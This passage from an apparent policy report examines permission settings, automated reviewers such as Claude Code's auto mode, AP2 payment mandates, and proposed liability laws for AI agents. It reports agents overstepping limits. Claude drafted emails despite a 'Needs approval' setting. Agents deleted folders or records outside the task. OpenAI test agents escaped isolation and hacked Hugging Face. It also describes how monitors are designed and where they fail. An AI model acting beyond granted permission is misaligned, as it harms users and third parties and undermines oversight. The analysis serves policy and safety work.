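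*Fixed options* require the least effort from the user. A phone-style menu might offer "always", "once" and "never" for payments, but none of these limits bookings to refundable rooms. *Structured rules* are more precise. The user could allow a payment only if the price is under $600 and cancellation is free, though they would have to learn how to write such a rule. *Plain language* is both easy and flexible, since the user can simply write "Never book anything I can't cancel." Six of the 21 systems accepted plain-language instructions. Another five required no input from the user and predicted the policy from the request and its context.

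Software can apply a menu choice exactly as entered, but somebody or something has to interpret a sentence. A language model might count a room as cancellable even if the hotel keeps half the money. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that lets the user check the interpretation. For example, the user types a request for access to their July calendar, the system generates a formal permission, and the user can edit it before adding it. Removing the permission later may not end the access, because another permission might cover the same month. The user has to keep track of such overlaps.

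Enforcement can be deterministic, as B2C2's trading software was. For example, ordinary code could check whether the listing's refund field reads "free cancellation". A language model handles unusual listings better, but it may decide the same case differently on another day.

Michael and Roesner identified three aims in these proposals: little effort for the user, a formal specification of the policy, and deterministic enforcement. Each appeared in about half of the 21 systems, but no system fully achieved all three. Michael and Roesner think one could, since a few came close. Part of the difficulty is that either the user or a model has to turn a vague wish into an exact rule. This takes the user a lot of effort, while a model may produce a rule that is exact but wrong.

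Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems updated their policies from users' choices but gave them no way to prevent or reverse the updates. This is a serious weakness because a permission that the user cannot withdraw is hard to treat as continuing consent.

### Settings in commercial agents

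Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They gave each agent a small permission where they could, such as access to a new Gmail account, tried tasks under every setting, and then checked whether revoking the permission worked. These agents were generally better than the research proposals at letting users change their minds, but most users had to choose between frequent prompts and very little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

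Michael and Roesner set email drafting in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Anthropic has since started making automated review the default in most Claude apps, so the setting may now work differently.

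The inference was reasonable, since someone who asks for a draft hardly needs to be asked again whether they want it. But the user had picked a setting whose name meant that Claude would ask, and could turn the inference off only by removing Claude's access to the tool. If an unwanted action goes ahead this way, the company can hardly blame the user for not stopping it.

Users who had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, delete files in a folder could not revoke that permission within the app. A new session began without the permission, but an old session still had it even if the user reopened that session weeks later.

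### Extending an earlier choice to a new action

A standing permission saves effort only if it covers actions the user has not yet seen. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash to decide how far an earlier choice should reach. It describes each action by the source of the information (*s*), its destination (*d*), whether it is sensitive (*t*) and what the action does to it, such as reading or deleting (*E*). A new action *N* can go ahead under an earlier permission *P* if

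*sₙ* ⊑ *sₚ*, *dₙ* ⊑ *dₚ*, *tₙ* ⊑ *tₚ* and *Eₙ* ⊆ *Eₚ*

where ⊑ means "falls within" and ⊆ means that the permission includes every effect of the new action. A language model assigns the descriptions and can get them wrong, but ordinary code does the comparison.

In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry, and the agent wants to search a file for prices. ConLeash offers to allow searches of that file or of the whole sales folder, and the user chooses the folder. The agent can then search other files in the folder without asking. When it tries to search the user's entire home directory, ConLeash asks again because the permission covers only the sales folder. ConLeash would also ask before the agent deleted a file in that folder, because the user had allowed only reading. An ordinary "always allow" button for the search tool would have allowed the home directory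 search too.

Users can also set firm limits, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent transforms it, so it blocks an email containing such a file even if the agent compressed the file first. This catches some cases where permitted steps add up to a forbidden result.

In a study with 16 participants, ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls go ahead by reusing an earlier choice. Participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary button that covered the whole tool, presumably because ConLeash's narrower permissions felt safer. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote in their own words. The three failures involved vague instructions that many people would write, such as "don't touch my photos". The sample was small, and the 41.9% figure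 depends on how similar the tasks' actions were.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, stopped 6 in the version available that spring. The test favours ConLeash because the researchers defined the 291 cases using its categories. They also acknowledge that auto mode was designed to judge risk, not the scope of earlier consent. The difference between risk and scope mattered in one session, where an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode treated this as a routine local file operation, although the user had given permission only for the first project.

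Even a carefully drawn boundary may not fit every case. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six designs for managing permissions across three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but no design was best everywhere. In one example, someone emails to ask an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Only the user may know whether the sender is a relative, and approving one cousin's request reveals little about the next sender. Because the users were simulated, the comparison shows how the designs perform under assumed behaviour, including fatigue, rather than how real people would act.

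Software practitioners seem to like clear boundaries. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81.3% were more willing to grant access if its scope was clearly limited, and 50.5% set constraints before the agent started. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. ConLeash at least has the user choose the wider permission, whereas a system that turned ten hurried approvals into a permanent rule would make the user responsible for a policy they never considered.

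### How people use their own rules

If people wrote good rules in advance, they could decide once, calmly, instead of relying on their attention in the middle of a task. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

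The first group decided about every action. The second decided only about actions that a model had flagged. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Actions flagged by a model | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
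| Approvals when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules did worst, mainly because participants put off most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Every action involving private information went beyond the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants had chosen "never" for that category. They couldn't have known this in advance, and "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

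After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided about everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model is less certain. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, but the result was similar among the 94 participants who had joined before that. This group may have approved so much because setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish that.

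People also sometimes want an action they did not request. When the agent asked 31 participants in this group about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, all of them said yes, and many real travellers might be glad of the call. It is harder to explain why participants approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take.

These choices affect responsibility differently. An "allow" rule is reasonable evidence of consent to the ordinary actions in its category, although, as Matt Robb found with Muse, people can disagree about what the category includes. A "never" rule makes the company's failure obvious if the agent acts anyway. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so the user is in much the same position as someone with no rules. The same is true when a model refers an action back to the user. In Yan's second group, the model flagged all seven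 unrequested actions, but people approved nearly half of them, and the record would show those approvals as human decisions.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode usually approves or blocks actions without asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies the user's own rules, so an explicit "ask" rule still produces a prompt. Reading files and editing most files in the project folder generally need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to a second model, which by default blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, deleting cloud storage in bulk or changing a live system. The user can clear many of these blocks by approving the specific action.

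The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. As Anthropic explained when it introduced the feature, the reviewer does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. If the user has written "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer should block deployment until the user lifts that limit, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. Approvals must also be specific. Permission to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. A limit stated only in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a formal "deny" rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

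When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. The user can also find the blocked action in a list and approve another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This matters for judgement calls, because a reviewer that checks for danger can't replace asking users what they want. In the hotel case, a similar reviewer might not have flagged a $540 payment to a real hotel.

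The reviewer itself also struggles to work out what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with employees, who had not authorised them. The reviewer let 17% through, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but did not mention overwriting the project's shared history. A stricter reviewer would wrongly block more ordinary actions, though the tested version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000.

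Auto mode has spread quickly since the change of default in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, the documentation described it as the starting mode on every plan for people using recent versions in interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are an exception.

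### Harm in real sessions

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also looked for a difference in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant harm about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

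Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

People had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so this was not a randomised test. Anthropic also advised them to review high-stakes changes themselves. If they did, the manual sessions would have included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. The comparison could also be unfair to auto mode, which lets agents work longer and so gives them more chances to do damage in one session.

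Another problem is that Anthropic's percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not account for how often sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Anthropic's percentages would then imply about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven seriously harmful auto mode sessions, which are almost the same overall rates. These numbers are invented, but the percentages alone do not rule out something like them. Anthropic's comparison supports the view that auto mode is no more dangerous than typical manual approval, especially alongside the experiment, but it cannot show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

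### Who answers for what the reviewer approves

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, running in auto mode, to tidy up a project. The agent decides to delete an old database, the automated reviewer approves, and the database turns out to contain customer records. The developer never saw the command. Did responsibility return to the company when its model approved the deletion, or did the developer accept the result by using auto mode?

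The argument for holding the company responsible starts with the fact that its reviewer approved the deletion, "acting as a substitute for a human approver", as Anthropic puts it. If the company had hired people to approve commands for its customers and one of them had carelessly approved this deletion, it would plainly have to answer for that employee. Replacing the employee with a model should not change this, for the reasons Ayres and Balkin give. The company also writes the reviewer's default rules, chooses how cautious it is and measures how often it fails, while the developer typically sees none of the actions it approves.

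Anthropic still has to explain why its automated reviewer allowed the deletion, even if most developers would have approved it themselves. A taxi driver likewise has to explain a crash even if the passenger is a worse driver. Whether the reviewer left developers worse off is relevant to whether offering auto mode was reasonable, and the evidence suggests that it was.

People often consent to someone else's judgement without approving each decision. A client who tells a human travel agent to "book whatever you think is best" can't reject a sensible hotel just because they would have chosen another. A developer who picks auto mode accepts some risk in return for faster work, and Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". The developer also decides whether the agent can access customer records, and can add rules or switch back to manual approval. Holding the company responsible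 for every mistake could discourage safety work, if adding an imperfect reviewer exposed a company to more liability than letting its agent run with no checks.

That last worry is a good reason not to make the company pay automatically for everything its reviewer misses. It does not justify treating the choice of auto mode as consent to the deletion. The developer agreed, roughly, to "actions that the reviewer finds safe and within my request". They let a model make that judgement and accepted some risk that it would be wrong, but did not agree to lose the customer records. Accepting a risk may affect who pays for a loss, but the company still has to explain why its reviewer approved the action.

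How much blame each side deserves then depends on the details. If the developer had written "don't delete any databases" and the reviewer let the deletion through, most of the blame belongs to the company, because the developer had given the reviewer all the information it needed. If the developer had knowingly connected the agent to the only copy of the records, despite the warning about sensitive operations, the developer deserves a large share of the blame. If the database looked like disposable test data and nothing in the project suggested otherwise, perhaps nobody deserves much blame. Who bears the loss would then depend on the contract, which often favours the provider.

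None of this affects the rights of the customers whose records were deleted. They agreed to neither the mode nor the deletion, and they can still hold the developer's business to whatever duties it owed them.

### Can a default carry consent?

The developer discussed so far chose auto mode, but many users now get it by default. The first time a terminal session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows a notice at the top with a link to the documentation. This provides some disclosure, but users don't have to respond to the notice, and those who start typing may not have seen it. On some plans, Claude Code asks users who had previously set a different default once whether they want to switch, and keeps their setting if they decline. A user who agrees to switch has consented to the mode, but one who just starts typing below the notice may have consented only to the task.

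A pre-ticked box is not consent under the GDPR, so a preselected mode probably should not count as consent either. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, considers software that makes routine privacy choices for a user. Freiberger argues that, because of the GDPR's conditions for consent, such software should support the user's decisions and not act as their legal proxy. The user would set up a profile, review high-stakes choices and be able to check past ones. Freiberger leaves open who is responsible when the software makes a mistake. A person who has never opened the settings has done even less to authorise the software's choices than a user who has set up a profile.

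Most of what a coding agent does is not data processing that needs consent under the GDPR, so the GDPR's consent rule doesn't settle the matter. The software also has to start in some mode, and manual approval was itself a default that few people chose. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test has clearly agreed to let it run the test. That consent comes from the instruction, so a default that spares them a second confirmation doesn't wrong them.

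When the user's instruction doesn't cover an action, the default setting can reasonably permit it if most users would expect it and could easily reverse it. The default can't supply consent to a surprising or irreversible action, because the user has neither asked for it nor agreed to let a model decide about it. If the reviewer approves such an action, the company has a weaker defence than it would against a user who chose automated review. It can argue that the user could have changed the setting, but that argument is weak if the user didn't know the setting existed.

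A company could easily strengthen its position by asking every new user to pick a mode, on a screen explaining that the automated check will sometimes approve a dangerous action. The question takes a few seconds and appears once, so habituation is hardly a concern. But the answer would establish consent only to the mode, and only from the person who gave it. On business accounts, an administrator may choose for everyone. Anthropic reports that the healthcare company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employee in that position has little say in how the agent works, so the employer is responsible for the choice of mode, and the employee only for how they use the agent within it.

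## Signed instructions, action records and new laws

When an agent acts under a default setting or a standing permission, there may be little evidence of what the user wanted from a particular purchase. One remedy is a mandate, a record the user signs before the agent acts, stating what the agent is authorised to do and within what limits. The merchant and the payment company then check the purchase against it. Google's protocol for agent payments works this way. Several proposed laws would make companies keep records of what their agents do, or make them pay for the harm those agents cause.

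### What the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that current payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

An AP2 mandate carries a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the mandate and whether it has changed since. Each purchase involves two linked mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers what it may pay and how, and goes to the companies that process the payment.

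The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles, though one company can fill several of them. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the purchase. A *trusted surface*, such as a screen in a banking app, shows the mandates to the user and collects the user's approval. This surface must not rely on a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The table shows the other three roles.

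| Party | What it receives | What it checks before going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider (supplies the user's payment details, as a digital wallet does) | Payment mandate | The payment is within the user's limits |
| Merchant | Checkout mandate and a payment token | The purchase is the one it offered and is within the user's limits |
| Merchant's payment processor | The token, which can contain the payment mandate | The token is for this purchase |

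The agent receives the merchant's signed offer, the signed mandates, the payment token and a receipt for each mandate. It does not need to see the card number.

If the user is present, the merchant first signs a *checkout*, a statement of what it is selling and at what price. The trusted surface displays the purchase and the user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. Both mandates contain a *hash* of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone later changes the dates or the price, the hash no longer matches and the merchant has to reject the order. The hash also covers the room, whereas the payment codes that EU and UK banks use protect only the amount and the payee. But according to the specification, an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose when the user is there to approve the final purchase.

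AP2 makes more difference when the user is absent. Its examples include buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The user can't approve the final purchase in advance because its details aren't settled, so they sign *open* mandates that set limits on it. Before they sign, the agent has to repeat back its interpretation of their request.

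When the agent finds something suitable, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key. The open mandates specify that key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that the open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The merchant and the credential provider compare the closed mandates with the open ones. A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase fits the user's limits can refuse to continue until the user approves the final version.

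### A disputed booking

Suppose the hotel across town accepts AP2 bookings. The user types the same sentence as before, leaves for a meeting, and later disputes the $540 charge. The records would come about as follows:

1. The agent turns the sentence into limits: a hotel room, the conference dates, no more than $600 in total. The trusted surface displays them, and the user approves the open mandates with a fingerprint.
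2. The agent picks the room across town. The hotel signs a checkout with its address, the three nights, the $540 price and the no-refund terms.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that $540 is within the limit and issues a payment token.
4. The hotel checks the purchase against its own offer and the user's limits, then takes the payment.
5. The hotel and its payment processor each sign a receipt.

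Whoever handles the dispute can recompute the hash of the checkout, confirm that both mandates contain it, and match each mandate to its receipt. If everything matches, the hotel can show that the user approved a $600 limit and that the agent accepted this room on these terms. That makes it hard for the user to argue that a thief made the booking, and it also prevents the hotel from claiming that it offered different terms.

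None of this gets the user their money back. The hotel complied with all the limits, but none of them mentioned location. The agent made the mistake in step 1, when it left out something the user took for granted, and AP2 does not cover how an agent turns a request into limits. Adding "within one mile of the venue" might not be simple. The merchant's check must run on deterministic code, so someone has to define each new type of limit in advance and specify how to test it. It would be fairly easy to define a limit on refund terms, but much harder to define one for "a quiet neighbourhood".

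AP2 is more useful when an agent breaks an explicit limit. If the agent had tried to book the $720 room, the credential provider should have refused to issue a token, so there would be nothing to dispute. If the provider issued one anyway, the mandate would show that the provider had failed to make a required check.

AP2 might also stop an agent from booking the same room 20 times, because it forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. But this rule depends on the agent following it, and the agent is the part that has malfunctioned. The safeguard would be more reliable if the credential provider also tracked which mandates the agent had used.

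The value of the evidence depends partly on who signed it. In one version of AP2, the user signs with their own key. In another, the agent's provider signs after the user approves, and merchants accept the signature because the provider is on a list of trusted companies. The provider's signature proves only that the provider reported an approval. If the user denies approving the limits, the main evidence against them comes from the provider, the other party to the dispute.

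Even a signature from the user's own key is little evidence that the user paid attention, because a person who approves the limits by reflex leaves the same signature as one who reads every line. AP2 describes its records as evidence of what the user "saw", but they show only what the trusted surface was supposed to display.

### A charge that doesn't match the task

In August, Luitel (2026) described a different kind of dispute in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the user's task.

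Luitel traces the problem to the way websites let software act for their users. The software presents an access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. If the token permits checkout, the retailer has no reason to refuse the order, because the instruction not to buy never leaves the provider.

Luitel thinks that five things would have to be in place to settle such a dispute:

- The provider signs a record of which account gave which task to which agent.
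- It turns the request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user approves these limits, and the provider keeps the original request so that investigators can compare the two.
- A random reference number for the task travels with every request and appears in each company's records.
- The retailer checks the limits before it completes a sale.
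- Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

In the shirt case, the retailer would block the purchase, and the user would get a plain-language receipt explaining why.

According to Luitel, AP2 meets some of these requirements. But it does not specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records, or how anyone can retrieve them. Retrieval could be a serious problem for a user, because a card company may hold the payment mandate without the checkout mandate, which identifies the purchase. Under AP2, the merchant or the shopping agent is supposed to supply the checkout mandate, but these are the parties the user is most likely to be in dispute with.

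AP2 would probably stop the shirt purchase in the simplest case. The retailer needs a checkout mandate to complete the sale, and a user who only wanted a search would not have signed one. But suppose the user had signed an open mandate the day before, allowing the agent to buy any shirt under $30, and it had not expired. AP2 leaves the agent to work out which mandate applies, so the agent could use that one for today's shirt. The purchase would pass every check, and the charge would be linked to a genuine mandate that the user had signed for a different task. The agent could also use a saved card at a shop that doesn't support AP2, where there would be no mandate.

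### The privacy cost of good records

The user's original request is often the best evidence of what they wanted, but it may be very private. For example, "Find a hotel near the fertility clinic, and don't use the joint card" would settle a dispute about the hotel's location, but would also reveal a medical matter and a secret kept from a spouse.

AP2 restricts what each company learns. The agent shares only the limits relevant to a purchase, and the payment companies can use a hash of the checkout to confirm that two documents match without seeing what the user bought. A plain hash could be guessed. For example, a hotel has only so many rooms, dates and prices, so a company could hash every combination and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires merchants to sign each checkout with a method that adds a random element, so that outsiders can't do this.

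Another risk is that companies could use Luitel's task reference to combine what they know about a person. The reference contains no name, but it appears in several companies' records. Luitel recommends making it short-lived and visible only to companies involved in the task.

These measures restrict what companies pass to each other, but the agent's provider may still have the request, the calendar and every hotel the agent looked at. Keeping all of this indefinitely would preserve excellent evidence, but it would also give the provider a detailed record of each customer's life. For ordinary purchases, it seems reasonable to keep the full record until the deadline for disputing the payment, then delete it unless someone has complained. This would work less well for harm discovered later, such as the misuse of a home address.

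### Who would have to do what

AP2 is voluntary and leaves others to decide questions of liability. The table compares laws, proposals and guidance that could fill some of the gaps, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they would mainly have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Agent providers and large online platforms | Providers keep records and meet standards of care; platforms give agents access | Senate bill, in committee |
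| SAFE AI Act (US) | AI developers | Accept liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | House discussion draft |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Companies that deal with consumers | Avoid manipulative design and other unfair practices | Commission proposal |
| Model rules on digital assistants (Europe) | Suppliers of assistants and the businesses that deal with them | Keep consumers in control of their assistants | Model for legislators, not law |
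| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Design systems that people can oversee | Law, but not yet applicable |
| Framework for agentic AI (Singapore) | Organisations that deploy agents | Decide which actions need human approval | Voluntary guidance |

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though Warner could reintroduce it.

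The bill is partly a competition measure. Under the discussion draft published in June, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let a user's chosen agent act on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent's authority must be limited in scope, documented and revocable, and its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The draft sets these duties, among others, for the agent:

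- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request.
- It must not pass its authority to another company's AI system unless the user has expressly and specifically allowed this.

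In the hotel case, these duties would help the user more than a signed mandate would. Someone who asks for "a hotel for the conference" can reasonably expect one near the conference, even if the limits they approved did not mention location. The standard of care is also close to what a careful human travel agent would have done.

The draft also provides that nobody can waive these duties through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". A provider therefore couldn't excuse a careless choice on the grounds that the user had approved a vague set of limits with a fingerprint. This differs sharply from the rules on order pages and sign-up screens, which let a company shift risk to the user by showing the right text before the click.

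However, breaking a duty would not automatically entitle the user to a refund. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The firm points out that the bill does not divide such losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

The FTC would handle enforcement and would count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. But the June draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only if they form "a pattern or practice", so one bad booking would probably not be enough. Users could complain to the FTC, which can sometimes win refunds for consumers in court, but it is unlikely to bring a case over one $540 room. The draft would also have a group of federal agencies propose ways to prevent harm from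 agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, though it mentions only harm to businesses and the government.

The draft calls for an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and a mechanism that promptly notifies the platform. This could help Wells Fargo and its customers, because the bank can't always see when a customer has withdrawn an agent's access elsewhere. The draft's definition of online services includes personal finance, so these requirements could cover the largest banks.

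The record-keeping duty is less complete. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the companies involved in a task. In the shirt case, the provider would have a real-time record of the purchase, but the retailer would not have to keep a matching reference. The June draft also exempts records that the user told the agent to delete. This protects privacy, but a user who clears their history could destroy evidence they later need.

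Under the bill, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop technical standards for verifiable delegation and auditable records. NIST had already published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. According to Luitel, the draft's proposed first project covers agents that work inside organisations and leaves public-facing and individual agents for later.

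### Liability to people outside the transaction

A mandate is of little use to someone who never dealt with the agent's owner. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that in July 2026, AI agents hacked into systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, so no one could use a record of consent to decide who should pay for the damage.

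The proposed SAFE AI Act deals with this kind of harm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who announced an outline in November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. (A separate bill with the same short name, described in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), concerns AI-generated sexual images.)

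The rule could also matter for everyday agents. The buyer whom Meta's agent sent to Matt Robb's home was a third party, as are customers whose records a coding agent deletes from a company's database. The user with the badly placed hotel room is presumably not a third party, because they set the agent to work, so they would still have to rely on their contract with the provider.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as "unintended". Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent deletes the customer records. The company that built the model did not intend the deletion. If that makes the deletion "unintended", the rule would cover most serious mistakes by agents. But if an action counts as intended whenever it falls within the user's instruction, the company could escape liability by arguing that "tidy up" included deleting records. The dispute would then depend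 on the record of what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it.

Similarly, the CLAIM Act, a bill from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Both proposals would go further than California's AB 316, which only removes a defence.

### European proposals for consumers

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. This would reduce the differences that arose when 27 countries each put the directive into their own law. The act is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text.

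It would also add rules on addictive design, unfair personalisation, misleading prices, unfair contracts and *dark patterns* (designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make). The rules on dark patterns could affect permission screens. For example, a company might show a bright "Always allow" button above a faint "Ask me each time" link. A user who pressed the button would leave a clear record of a choice the company had pushed them into.

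The EU order button rule is in a different law, the Consumer Rights Directive. In the same package, the Commission proposed amending that directive to reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection.

The order button shows how poorly rules designed for human shoppers can fit agents. The words "order with obligation to pay" warn a person who is about to spend money. If an agent presses the button, the trader has complied with the rule, but the consumer never sees the warning. Christoph Busch, a German law professor, has argued for consumer law suited to agents. The law could preserve the button's purpose by requiring the same clear warning when the consumer authorizes the agent to pay.

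The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts model laws, has written model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Broadly, they treat an assistant's actions as those of the consumer using it, much as UETA does in the United States. In return, consumers should be able to adjust the assistant's settings and switch it off, and its supplier should disclose conflicts of interest. These rules would help a user whose agent secretly favoured hotels that paid commission, but would do less for a user whose agent chose badly without such a conflict.

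### Oversight duties and approval checkpoints

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

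This is different from requiring a confirmation click. A person may oversee a system well without approving each step if they can see what it is doing and stop it. Approving 100 prompts by reflex is not good oversight. Article 14 requires specific approvals only when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face. At least two people then generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

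Article 14 would rarely apply to the agents that most consumers and programmers use, because an agent that books hotels or edits code is ordinarily outside the high-risk category. That category covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The EU has also postponed the duties, which will apply from December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

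Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, covers agents more directly but is voluntary. It advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works.

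Under this approach, the hotel agent could read the calendar and compare rooms without asking, but would stop before paying for a room the user couldn't cancel. A cost-benefit analysis would lead to nearly the same rule. However, the framework lets each organisation decide where to put its checkpoints, so a provider that wants fast bookings could decide that $540 is not a high-stakes payment.

### Cost, blame and more prompts

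Companies will object to the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act to strain businesses that rely on targeted advertising, because agents could not use customers' data for that purpose. Providers might have to charge subscriptions instead. The conditions for secure access to platforms are "not yet in place", according to Tech Policy Press' article on the discussion draft, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. The June draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so hobbyists would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's new interface.

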